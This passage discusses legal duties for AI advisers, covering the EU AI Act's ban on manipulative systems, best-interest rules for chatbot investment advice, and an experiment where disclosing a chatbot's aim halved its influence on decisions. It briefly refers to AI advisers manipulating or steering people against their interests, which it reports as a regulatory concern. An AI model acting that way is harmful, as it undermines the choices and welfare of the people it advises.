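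Other rules govern the adviser's conduct. The AI Act bans manipulative systems, but only if they seriously impair people's decisions and cause or threaten significant harm. Financial law is stricter. According to Greubel and colleagues, a European firm that gives investment advice must act in the client's best interests whether a person or a chatbot gives the advice, and an American broker can't meet the equivalent duty through disclosure alone. They suggest also requiring firms to screen out any product that is worse than an available alternative in every respect, unless something about the client justifies it.

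Such a duty has an advantage over disclosure under a deadline because it takes none of the customer's time. A doctor with ten seconds to decide won't read a disclosure in the software's instructions. The doctor could read it beforehand, as participants did in the experiment where stating the chatbot's aim halved its influence, but nobody has tested whether people still remember and use such a warning weeks later, during a busy shift.
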